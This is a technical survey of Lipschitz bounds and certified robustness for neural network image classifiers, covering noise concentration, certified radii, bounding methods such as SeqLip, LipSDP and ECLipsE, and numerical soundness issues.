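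Let A be the set where f is at or above its median. Since f is L-Lipschitz, it is at most Lr below its median at any point within distance r of A. Setting r = t/L shows that f falls more than t below its median with probability at most G(−t/(Lσ)). A linear feature with Lipschitz constant L has exactly this probability, so no nonlinear feature with the same constant can have a heavier tail around its median.

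### The mean itself can shift

Concentration limits the spread of a feature around its noisy mean, but that mean may be far from the clean value. For example, the distance f(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖ from a fixed clean image x is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. Its clean value is 0, and its noisy value is ‖w‖, which is about 5.54 on virtually every sample. The spread is only 0.07, as concentration requires, but the feature has moved by almost as much as the worst-case bound allows.

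In general, the shift is at most L E‖w‖, which is at most Lσ√d. For a linear feature it is zero, because the noise has mean zero.

Common network operations can also produce a large shift. For example, a feature can sum the absolute values of all d entries and divide by √d. Where no entry is zero, its gradient has d entries of ±1/√d, so the gradient's length is 1 and the feature is 1-Lipschitz. The feature is 0 on a blank image, where every entry is 0. Gaussian noise gives each entry an average absolute value of about 0.8σ, which raises the feature to about 0.8σ√d, or 4.4 in the running example. Scattering features also average absolute values, so noise raises them in blank regions, and averaging over a wider window doesn't remove the shift.

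One way to find the noisy mean is to compute the feature on many noisy copies of the input and average the results, which is the idea behind randomised smoothing.

### The certified radius of a label

For a classifier, it usually matters most whether noise can change the label. Suppose the vector of scores F(x) is L-Lipschitz as a whole. Let y be the class with the highest score, and let the margin M be the gap between that score and the next highest.

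Noise w moves the score vector by some vector u with ‖u‖ ≤ L‖w‖. The gap between class y and any other class j then changes by u_y − u_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |u_y − u_j| ≤ √2‖u‖, with equality when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions and all the others stay still. Every gap therefore shrinks by at most √2L‖w‖. Since every gap is at least M to begin with, the label cannot change as long as

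‖w‖ < M/(√2L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Brau and colleagues give the same result for a family of distances that includes the Euclidean distance. The factor √2 depends on bounding the scores jointly. If we knew only that each score separately had Lipschitz constant L, one could fall by L‖w‖ while another rose by L‖w‖, and the radius would be M/(2L), about 29% smaller.

Sometimes the certified radius equals the distance to the nearest input with a different label. For example, if the two scores are the two coordinates of a point, then L = 1. At the point (2, 1), the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is the distance from (2, 1) to the line where the coordinates are equal. For most classifiers, the radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label.

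Bounding the differences between scores directly can give a larger radius. If K is a Lipschitz bound for F_y − F_j, then this difference stays positive within a distance of (F_y − F_j)/K, which is an improvement when K is below √2·L. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) splits a classifier with N classes into N − 1 such comparisons and takes the smallest radius.

The margin alone is a poor measure of robustness. A network with a margin of 50 and a Lipschitz bound of 1,000 has a certified radius of 0.035, while a 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of 0.2 has a certified radius of 0.14. Brau and colleagues stress that the certificate shows only that the label is stable. If the classifier labels an image of a dog as a cat, a large radius means it will also label slightly altered versions of that image as cats.

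### What the guarantees say about one noisy image

Papers on certified robustness often report results at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. With L = 1, certifying an image at this radius requires a margin of 0.2. The table applies each guarantee to an image with that margin, for a classifier with 10 scores and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1.

| Guarantee | Figure | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
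| Worst case | The score vector moves by at most about 5.54 | The label may change, since the margin is only 0.2 |
| Mean square, general bound | Root-mean-square change of at most 5.54 | No more than the worst case |
| Mean square, first order | Root-mean-square change of at most 0.32 | The scores usually move far less than 5.54, if the Jacobian stays nearly constant |
| Concentration | The gap between two scores has a standard deviation of at most 0.14 around its noisy mean | The label is reliable if the noisy mean gap is several times 0.14 |
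| Certified radius | The label is constant within a distance of 0.14 | No disturbance of that size can change the label, even a deliberate one |

The noise in this example is 39 times longer than the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it. For typical Gaussian noise to fit within that radius of 0.14, σ would have to be about 0.0025, which is less than two-thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

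Even a much larger certified radius does not, in general, protect against this noise. For example, a two-class classifier could give each image x′ the score 5 − ‖x′ − x‖, where x is the clean image, and label x′ "cat" when the score is positive. The score is 1-Lipschitz, so x has a certified radius of 5. But almost all the noisy copies of x are more than 5.3 away from it, so the classifier mislabels them.

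The gap between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2. If the noise doesn't shift the mean gap, then by the one-sided concentration bound the gap has at most an exp(−1), or 37%, chance of falling from 0.2 to zero. For a linear classifier at a distance of 0.14 from the boundary, the exact probability is 7.9%. Even in the linear case, an error rate of 1% under this noise would require a distance of 0.23.

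### Random noise compared with the worst direction

The certified radius is a lower bound on the length of the shortest disturbance that changes the label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much longer the disturbance has to be when its direction is random. For a linear classifier, the shortest disturbance is perpendicular to the boundary. A random unit vector in d dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√d in that direction, so a random disturbance must typically be roughly √d times as long to reach the boundary. For a 32×32 colour image, √d is about 55.

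Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who chooses the worst disturbance within a random subspace of m dimensions. The required length is then about √(d/m) times the shortest distance. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a disturbance only about 10 times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. This means that almost entirely random noise can still be dangerous if someone controls a small part of it.

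These estimates are accurate when m is large. For m of at least 250, the squared ratio lies between about 0.8 and 1.3 times d/m with high probability. For a single random direction, the ratio varies much more because some directions are almost parallel to the boundary. With two classes, the theorem guarantees, with probability above 70%, that the ratio lies between 0.31√d and 33√d.

Their result for nonlinear classifiers requires the boundary to be nearly flat. They measure flatness at a point by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there while staying on one side of it, and the theorem requires this radius to be large at every point, on both sides. If the nearest error is 0.14 away and d = 3,072, the condition for a single random direction is a radius of at least 2,170, and a further constant makes it stricter. The set of all such images is only 55 across from corner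 to corner, so the boundary would have to be almost a plane.

To check whether real networks behave this way, Fawzi and colleagues tested four image classifiers on 1,000 images each: two versions of the small, early network LeNet, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19. They searched for the smallest disturbance that changed the label, both in the whole space and in random subspaces. When the subspace had 1% of the dimensions, the average ratio of the two sizes was between 1.04 and 1.10 times the prediction.

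This is good evidence for √(d/m) down to that size, which is about 31 dimensions for the 32×32 images. The results table doesn't include the case of a single random direction, which they illustrate on one photograph of a cauliflower. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, studies random noise directly and reports that bounds based on √d accurately predict the response of deep image classifiers to it.

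### Errors in noise and the nearest error

The √d gap can make random noise look harmless. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to argue that even rare errors under noise point to an error very close to the clean image. If a linear classifier has an error rate of μ under Gaussian noise, its nearest error is at a distance of exactly

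−σG⁻¹(μ),

where G⁻¹ is the inverse of G. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.23, about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.48.

Ford and colleagues tested whether neural networks follow this formula. For images from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets, they found the value of σ at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss and keeps the result within a set distance of the original. Most results were close to the linear prediction. The network trained on adversarial examples differed most from the prediction, and its errors were further away than predicted.

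Such a search can miss closer errors, so the measured distances are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest error. Individual images can also differ considerably from the average. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle, which implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189. When Ford and colleagues let the search end at any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024.

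Ford and colleagues also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. If the classifier misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies of an image, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σG⁻¹(μ), with equality when the errors fill a half-space (everything on one side of a plane). With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

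The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Suppose a classifier is correct everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong everywhere else. About 1% of noisy copies have noise longer than 5.71, so the error rate is about 1%. The median noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, in agreement with the theorem, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest one. The claim that errors on noisy copies imply errors close to the clean image therefore depends on the measurements, which show that the boundaries of the tested networks behave roughly like planes.

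The inequality also gives a guarantee in the other direction. Suppose that at least half of the noisy copies get the correct label with a certified radius of 36/255. The median distance from a noisy copy to an error is then at least 0.14, so with σ = 0.1 the error rate is at most 7.9%, whatever the shape of the boundary. A certificate for the clean image gives no such limit, as the classifier with a radius of 5 shows.

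One network that Ford and colleagues tested resisted one kind of small disturbance but performed worse under random noise than an ordinarily trained network. It was a digit classifier trained to resist small changes to every pixel, and earlier work had found that it does so by thresholding pixel values. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinarily trained network.

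Strong random noise also causes many errors in ordinary networks. Ford and colleagues found that Inception v3, an image classifier trained on clean ImageNet photographs, was 75.9% accurate on clean images but averaged 40.3% across five strengths of Gaussian noise. These figures are from 2019 and may not describe current systems, since newer models are more accurate on clean images.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared a network's ordinary test errors with its adversarial errors on an artificial image task whose true class boundary was known. With training that approximated unlimited data, the ordinary errors were mostly near this boundary, on images that people also find difficult, while adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere, often on easy images.

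This doesn't contradict the results of Ford and colleagues, who studied errors on noisy images instead of ordinary test errors. Kindermans and Staats also found that training with Gaussian noise removed most adversarial errors, and that the rest tended to be near the true boundary.

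## How is the Lipschitz constant of a trained network bounded, and can the bound be trusted?

The label is guaranteed to stay the same within the certified radius M/(√2L) only if L is at least as large as the network's true Lipschitz constant. Overestimating L preserves this guarantee but makes the radius smaller than it could be. Nobody knows how to compute the exact constant of a large network, so researchers look for upper bounds that are low and quick to compute.

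### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs whose output is the sum of the hidden values. Let aᵢ be the row of weights that feeds neuron i. At any input, some neurons are active and the rest output zero, so the gradient is the sum of the aᵢ for the active neurons. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest such sum that any input can produce. With 100 neurons, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sums to compare.

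Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Let σ be a list with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The squared length of the sum of the active neurons' contributions to the gradient is a convex quadratic function of σ. Maximising such a function over a cube, where each σᵢ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, is a known NP-hard problem. A convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner, so the maximum is the same if every σᵢ must be 0 or 1. Scaman and Virmaux choose the weights so that some input produces each corner, which means that a fast method for computing the Lipschitz constant would also solve the cube problem. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute the constant for all such networks in time polynomial in their size.

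The theorem is about exact values in the worst case, so it does not rule out good upper bounds, or exact answers on small networks. For a network with only two inputs, for example, a fine grid of points gives a very accurate estimate.

### How loose the product bound can be

The product bound multiplies the spectral norms of the layers. For example, a network can apply W₁ = diag(10, 0.1), then a ReLU, then W₂ = diag(0.1, 10), where diag(a, b) multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But the network multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and then 0.1, and the second by 0.1 and then 10, so the scalings cancel. Its output is the ReLU of its input, and its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

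The bound is loose because the direction that W₁ stretches most is the one that W₂ shrinks. The product is exact only if the activation can map each layer's most-stretched output direction onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux point out that the activation can do little to align these directions, since it can only scale individual coordinates. The error compounds with depth, so five copies of this pair in a row have a product bound of 10¹⁰ but a true constant of 1.

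Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip applies the same idea to networks that aren't simple chains. It goes through the network's operations in order. At each operation, it multiplies the bound for each input by the largest possible derivative with respect to that input, then adds the results. For a chain of layers, this gives the product bound.

### SeqLip

SeqLip, also by Scaman and Virmaux, accounts for the mismatch between neighbouring layers. For a ReLU network, the Jacobian is a product of weight matrices with a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones between each neighbouring pair, one entry per neuron. SeqLip looks for the worst pattern of zeros and ones at each activation layer separately, without requiring that a real input produce these patterns.

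To separate the layers, it writes each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values and U and V are rotations (possibly with reflections). It then splits every Σ between two activation layers into two square roots and gives one to each side. This leaves one factor per activation layer,

max over σ of ‖Σ̃ᵢ₊₁ Vᵢ₊₁ᵀ diag(σ) Uᵢ Σ̃ᵢ‖,

where Σ̃ is the share of Σ that belongs to that factor. Multiplying the factors gives the SeqLip bound. In the example there is only one activation layer, so SeqLip maximises ‖W₂ diag(σ) W₁‖ = ‖diag(σ₁, σ₂)‖, which gives the exact answer, 1.

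In the most favourable case, each layer has one dominant singular value and the dominant directions of different layers are unrelated. Each activation layer then lowers the bound by a factor of about π in wide networks, so a network with five linear layers and four activation layers between them has a bound lower by a factor of about π⁴ ≈ 97.

Scaman and Virmaux tested trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, for which a grid search gives a value close to the truth:

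| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers, SeqLip is about one eighth of the product bound but still 144 times the grid value. It maximizes over activation patterns that no input produces, and it multiplies factors whose worst cases may not occur together.

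A layer of 20 neurons has about a million patterns, which a computer can check one by one. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the worst pattern by gradient ascent. Their result was within 1% of the exact SeqLip value wherever they could compare the two. But this search can stop short of the maximum, so its result is an estimate and not a proven upper bound. Their figure for the image classifier AlexNet is also an estimate, and it uses only the 200 largest singular values of each layer.

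### LipSDP: activation slopes as quadratic constraints

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019, and most later methods build on it. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, restate it in a general form. Instead of examining patterns of active neurons, it uses one fact about the activation. Suppose the input of a neuron changes by a and its output by h. If the activation's slope is always between 0 and 1, as for the ReLU, then h lies between 0 and a, so

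h(a − h) ≥ 0.

Now take a network with one hidden layer. Let δ be the change in the input and h the vector of changes after the activation. The changes before the activation are a = W₁δ, and the output changes by W₂h. Give each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and look for values that satisfy

L²‖δ‖² − ‖W₂h‖² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢhᵢ(aᵢ − hᵢ) for all δ and h.

The right-hand side is nonnegative for changes that actually occur in the network, and so is the left-hand side. Therefore ‖W₂h‖ ≤ L‖δ‖, and L is a valid Lipschitz bound.

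In the example, L = 1 works with λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 100. Moving everything to the left-hand side gives

(δ₁ − 0.1h₁)² + (δ₂ − 10h₂)²,

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore finds the true constant here.

For larger networks, a computer has to find the multipliers. The difference between the two sides is a quadratic expression in δ and h, and it is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalues). The entries of this matrix depend linearly on L² and the multipliers, so minimising L² is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

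LipSDP can still overestimate the constant, because it lets each neuron's slope vary from 0 to 1 regardless of which slopes real inputs produce. It also requires much more computation for deep networks. Its matrix has a row and a column for each input entry and hidden neuron, so a 70-layer network with 120 neurons per layer needs about 8,300 of each. Xu and Sivaranjani say the computation grows exponentially with depth. This seems too strong, since the number of rows and columns grows only in proportion to depth, and standard solvers take time polynomial in that number. In practice, though, these solvers run out of time or memory on deep networks.

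Using one multiplier for each layer instead of one for each neuron takes less computation. In the example, a single λ has to replace both 0.01 and 100. The best choice is about 50, and the bound rises from 1 to 50. Cutting the network into pieces, bounding each one and multiplying the results also saves time, but it brings back the looseness of the product bound at every cut.

### ECLipsE and other scalable methods

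Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most of LipSDP's large matrix is zero. Xu and Sivaranjani's earlier method, ECLipsE (2024), uses this to check the matrix one layer at a time. Let Λᵢ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers for layer i, suitably rescaled. Starting from M₀ = I, it computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ

for each hidden layer. For a network with N layers, if every Mᵢ is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are above zero), then

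L² = ‖W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ‖

gives a valid bound. This step loses nothing compared with checking the whole matrix. Any loss comes from choosing the multipliers in sequence, because ECLipsE fixes each Λᵢ after looking only one layer ahead.

ECLipsE chooses each Λᵢ by solving a small semidefinite programme. ECLipsE-Fast uses one multiplier per layer and a formula, λᵢ = 2/‖WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ‖. In the example, λ₁ = 2/100 = 0.02, which makes M₁ = diag(0.01, 0.019999) and L² about 5,000. The methods compare as follows:

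| Method | Bound (true constant 1) |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 100 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 70.7 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 50.0 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 1 |
| ECLipsE | 1 |
| SeqLip | 1 |

ECLipsE matches LipSDP here because the two problems are identical when there is only one hidden layer. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, explain why the order of the semidefinite methods holds more generally. The product bound and ECLipsE-Fast both correspond to particular choices of multipliers that satisfy LipSDP's constraint, so both are valid, and the full LipSDP never gives a looser bound than either. Syed and Hu derive further formulas for the multipliers in the same way.

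Xu and Sivaranjani compared running times on randomly generated networks with five inputs and two outputs. With 40 neurons per layer and a ten-minute limit, SeqLip failed even at five layers. LipSDP gave some of the tightest bounds, but its running time rose steeply with depth, while ECLipsE's rose linearly. ECLipsE-Fast was almost instantaneous. For networks of 30 to 70 layers with 60 to 120 neurons each, LipSDP could not finish within an hour unless Xu and Sivaranjani split the network into pieces.

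In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) bounded how much a control system containing a neural network amplifies disturbances. They tested networks of up to 5,000 layers, with 50 neurons per layer, on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The full semidefinite programme for the network and system together ran out of memory at 80 layers. EP-LipSDP, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum, worked at 100 layers but not at 5,000. At that depth, ECLipsE took more than an hour, and only the variants that use formulas finished.

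In one test system with a 100-layer network, the amplification bound was 7.35 when the network's Lipschitz bound came from EP-LipSDP and 7.67 when it came from ECLipsE. Of the formula-based variants, ECLipsE-GC, which estimates eigenvalues from the sizes of matrix entries, gave 9.47, and ECLipsE-SN, which rescales by spectral norms, gave 14.74. A lower number reflects a tighter Lipschitz bound, although these numbers aren't Lipschitz constants of the network.

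Width is a greater obstacle than depth because each Mᵢ has as many rows and columns as its layer has neurons. A convolutional layer that produces 64 channels of 224 by 224 values has about 3.2 million outputs, so its Mᵢ would have about 10¹³ entries. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work, and their results come from much narrower networks.

### Bounds that hold near one input

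Local bounds can be much lower than global ones because many activations have a nearly fixed slope within a small ball around an input. ECLipsE-Gen-Local uses this layer by layer, bounding how fast the value entering each neuron's activation can change with the network's input. Multiplying this bound by the ball's radius limits how far that value can move from its value at the centre, which narrows the range of slopes the activation can have. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope ranges never worsen the best bound from the full semidefinite programme.

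The matrix A from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and a ReLU after it, shows how this works. At the input (1, −2), the two neurons receive 3 and −6. The rows have lengths 3 and 6.40, so in a ball of radius 0.5 these values stay within 3 ± 1.5 and −6 ± 3.2. The first neuron is always active and the second never is, which fixes both slopes and gives the exact local constant, 3. In a ball of radius 1.1, both ranges include zero, so either neuron could switch and the method can no longer use local information.

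For a 30-layer network with 128 neurons per layer, the product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. As the ball shrank, the bounds from the two more accurate versions of ECLipsE-Gen-Local approached 0.0015, the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. No valid bound for the ball can be lower than that. The agreement is impressive, but the network was nearly constant around this point, and the most accurate version's bound dropped sharply only when the radius reached 1/25.

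Xu and Sivaranjani also report bounds more than 10⁷ times lower than LipSDP's for a 40-layer network. The two sets of bounds aren't directly comparable, because theirs cover only a ball of radius 1 while LipSDP's cover all inputs, and because they split the network into pieces for LipSDP.

A more useful test is how the bound affects certified radii. If L is valid in a ball of radius ε around an image, the certified radius is the smaller of ε and M/(√2L), because the bound does not apply outside the ball. On a small digit classifier trained to have a low Jacobian norm, Xu and Sivaranjani found an average certified radius 6.14 times the one from the product bound. They used 20 test images, so the factor is only a rough guide for other images or networks.

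### Lower bounds from sampled Jacobians

The norm of the Jacobian at any input is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Taking the largest norm among many sampled inputs gives a tighter lower bound, and the true constant lies between this and any upper bound. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, Scaman and Virmaux found a lower bound of 107.8 and an upper bound, the product bound, of 4.5 million. These differ by a factor of about 42,000, and the true constant could lie anywhere between them.

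Lower bounds can also be far below the true constant. For the ten-layer network with two inputs, the grid search found a Jacobian norm of 17.1, while the largest norm on the data was 10.0 and simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective, reached only 5.77. In hundreds or thousands of dimensions a fine grid is impossible, and nobody can tell how much a search has missed.

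Luo and colleagues use gradient ascent on the input to increase the norm of the gradient. This suits smooth activations. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is constant within each region of the input space, so small changes to the input usually leave the Jacobian's norm unchanged and give the search no ascent direction.

A sampled Jacobian can show that a claimed upper bound is false, but it can't replace one. The product bound of 4.5 million may make every certified radius too small to be useful. Replacing it with the sampled value of 107.8 would make the radii 42,000 times larger, but they would no longer be proven.

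### Power iteration and Gram iteration

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a radius that contains an input with a different label. The theorems behind the product bound and LipSDP guarantee soundness when the computed numbers are correct. However, even the product bound requires the spectral norm of every layer, and the usual way of computing that norm underestimates it.

The power method starts with a vector v, multiplies it by AᵀA, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that A stretches most, and ‖Av‖ is the estimate of the spectral norm. For convolutions, Scaman and Virmaux compute AᵀAv by automatic differentiation, so they don't need to write out the large matrix. Since v has length 1, ‖Av‖ can't exceed the spectral norm, so stopping early gives an underestimate.

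For the matrix A above, whose spectral norm is 6.708, starting in the direction (1, −0.9) gives these estimates:

| Steps | Power method | Certified radius for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.261 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 3.511 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 6.551 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 6.706 | 0.105 |

Suppose A computes the scores of two classes. Noise w changes the gap between the scores by w₁ + 5w₂, so noise of length 1/√26, or about 0.196, can close a gap of 1. Stopping after one step would certify a radius of 0.201, and the ball of that radius contains inputs with the other label. Starting exactly along (1, −1) is worse, because in exact arithmetic the estimate stays at 2.236 however many steps are taken.

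The errors multiply across layers. If the spectral norm estimate for each of 50 layers is 1% too low, the product is 39% too low and every radius is 65% too large. In an ordinary network, the product bound is often so loose that it remains above the true constant anyway. Networks trained to have a tight bound lack this margin.

Gram iteration avoids the problem by approaching the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It starts with G₀ = A and computes Gₜ₊₁ = GₜᵀGₜ at each step, which squares every singular value. After any number of steps t, including t = 0, the 2ᵗ-th root of the Frobenius norm of Gₜ is an upper bound on the spectral norm of A. For the same matrix, the bounds are 7.071, 6.729 and 6.7083 after zero, one and two steps.

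The overestimate shrinks quickly because the largest singular value soon dominates the others. For any matrix with 1,000 columns, the overestimate is at most 11.4% after five steps and 0.34% after ten. But if the spectral norm is 10, six steps raise it to 10⁶⁴, which is too large for the usual 32-bit format. A practical program therefore has to rescale the matrix at each step and keep track of the scale.

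Wang and colleagues suggest Gram iteration for computing the norms in ECLipsE-Fast. An error in the norm that sets λᵢ usually changes only how tight the bound is, provided that every Mᵢ stays positive definite. But the computed value of the final norm, which gives L, must be an upper bound on the true norm. Numerical solvers can also return multipliers that slightly violate the constraint, so Xu and Sivaranjani check the matrix inequality after each small programme and fall back on a formula if the check fails.

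### A formally verified certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, showed that earlier programs, which used a network's Lipschitz bound to certify images but had not been formally verified, were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. Because a certified percentage counts the certificates a program issues, an unsound program can report a high percentage for a network that isn't robust.

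They then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration instead of the power method. The proof covers the steps between the theorem and the final answer, where a mistake in the code or an approximation in the wrong direction would otherwise go unnoticed.

A formal proof of a certificate is stronger evidence than testing with attacks, which can only disprove the certificate by finding an adversarial example within the certified radius. The proof still depends on its assumptions, including that the network in use computes the same scores as the mathematical function in the specification.

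### Floating-point and low-precision arithmetic

Computers round most results to a fixed number of digits, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the theorem. Its outputs change in small jumps. If two extremely close inputs fall on opposite sides of a jump, the ratio of output change to input change can far exceed L.

An error bound repairs the guarantee. If rounding changes each score by at most e, it can reduce the gap between two scores by at most 2e at the clean image and by another 2e at the noisy one. The certified radius for the computed scores is therefore

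(M − 4e)/(√2L),

where M is the computed margin.

For scores between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000001 apart, so rounding the final scores hardly matters. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers are 0.0625 apart and e is 0.03125. With L = 1 and a computed margin of 0.1875, the correction reduces the radius from 0.133 to 0.044. The correction covers only the rounding of the final scores, and errors in earlier layers would reduce the radius further.

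Rounding the weights changes the network, so the bound must be computed from the rounded weights or include an allowance for the difference. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and storing it in a smaller format changes each weight by up to 0.001. If the errors are random, they typically add less than 0.04 to the spectral norm. If they all have the same size and sign, they can add as much as 1, which could raise a nonexpansive layer's Lipschitz constant from 1 to 2.

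## How do ordinary trained networks violate the requirement?

Ordinary training reduces errors on the training data and does little to keep the Lipschitz constant small. A trained convolutional network has a finite constant, but it is usually far too large for a useful guarantee. Dot-product self-attention has no finite constant over the whole input space.

### AlexNet's layer bounds

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the shortest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried. On a small network that classified handwritten digits, changes with an average length of about 1.6 reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 caused no errors, even though it was longer, at about 2.8.

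Joan Bruna, who had developed the scattering transform with Mallat, co-wrote the paper. Section 4.3 treats these failures as a lack of "additive stability" and bounds how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a disturbance by computing the layer's spectral norm. For a convolution, the Fourier transform gives a small matrix for each frequency, and the layer's norm is the largest singular value of any of these matrices.

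The Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their product is about 790,000, which leaves out the contrast-normalisation layers and their own Lipschitz constants. With L = 790,000, even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of 0.000009.

Szegedy and colleagues warned that these are upper bounds, so large values don't prove that adversarial examples exist. They added that small bounds guarantee there are none, which is true only if the margin is large enough. For example, a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a margin of 0.001 has a certified radius of just 0.0007.

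### A large margin that disappears within a short distance

A measured change in the scores is firmer evidence than an upper bound. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for ResNet-56, an ordinary convolutional network with skip connections. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, moves each by about a third of a brightness step.

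The gap between the top two scores therefore shrinks at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance. If the score vector has Lipschitz constant L, this gap can shrink at a rate of at most √2·L, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 103.

For comparison, they plot a 1-Lipschitz classifier around the same image, with a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34. The ordinary network has a margin 30 times as large but changes its label at less than a third of the distance. This is a single image, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such steep slopes are.

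### How the constant changes with training and width

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked a lower and an upper bound as networks trained without any Lipschitz control. The lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm on the training images, and the upper bound is the product bound. For a fully connected ReLU network on a small synthetic dataset, both grew many times over from their starting values:

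| Neurons per hidden layer | Growth of lower bound | Growth of upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 times | 66 times |
| 65,536 | 40 times | 10 times |

Khromov and Singh write that the two bounds rapidly diverge during training, but these factors imply that the ratio between them hardly changed in the narrower network and shrank fourfold in the wider one.

The Lipschitz constant may grow because of the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a network scales up the scores of images it already classifies correctly. But the constant also grew with a squared-error loss. Scaling up the scores multiplies the margin and the constant by the same factor, so a 63-fold rise in the constant doesn't mean the network became 63 times easier to fool.

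For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the upper and lower Lipschitz bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was around 10²⁷ before training, so it is almost uninformative about what the network learned.

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer than the product bound to the true Lipschitz constant, at least near real data. In a test with two-dimensional inputs, they sampled a million points across the whole domain and found a largest Jacobian norm of 144. The lower bound from the training points alone was 136, and the product bound was 389. The steepest points lay near the boundaries between classes, which passed close to the training data.

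In higher dimensions, the lower bound had to rely on selected inputs. For ResNet-18, the Jacobian norms at mixtures of the 1,000 ImageNet images that had the highest norms were less than twice as high as before mixing. Adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images raised the lower bound only slightly. The Lipschitz constant near the data is therefore unlikely to be close to the product bound.

In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, both bounds rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit all the training data, and then fell. The test loss followed the same pattern, known as double descent. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) also found a peak in the upper bound near this size for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for residual networks on CIFAR-10.

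A plausible explanation is that a network with barely enough parameters has to bend sharply to fit every training point, while a larger one can fit them more smoothly. Making a network wider can therefore lower its Lipschitz constant without explicit control, though nothing in these experiments suggests that it falls as low as 1.

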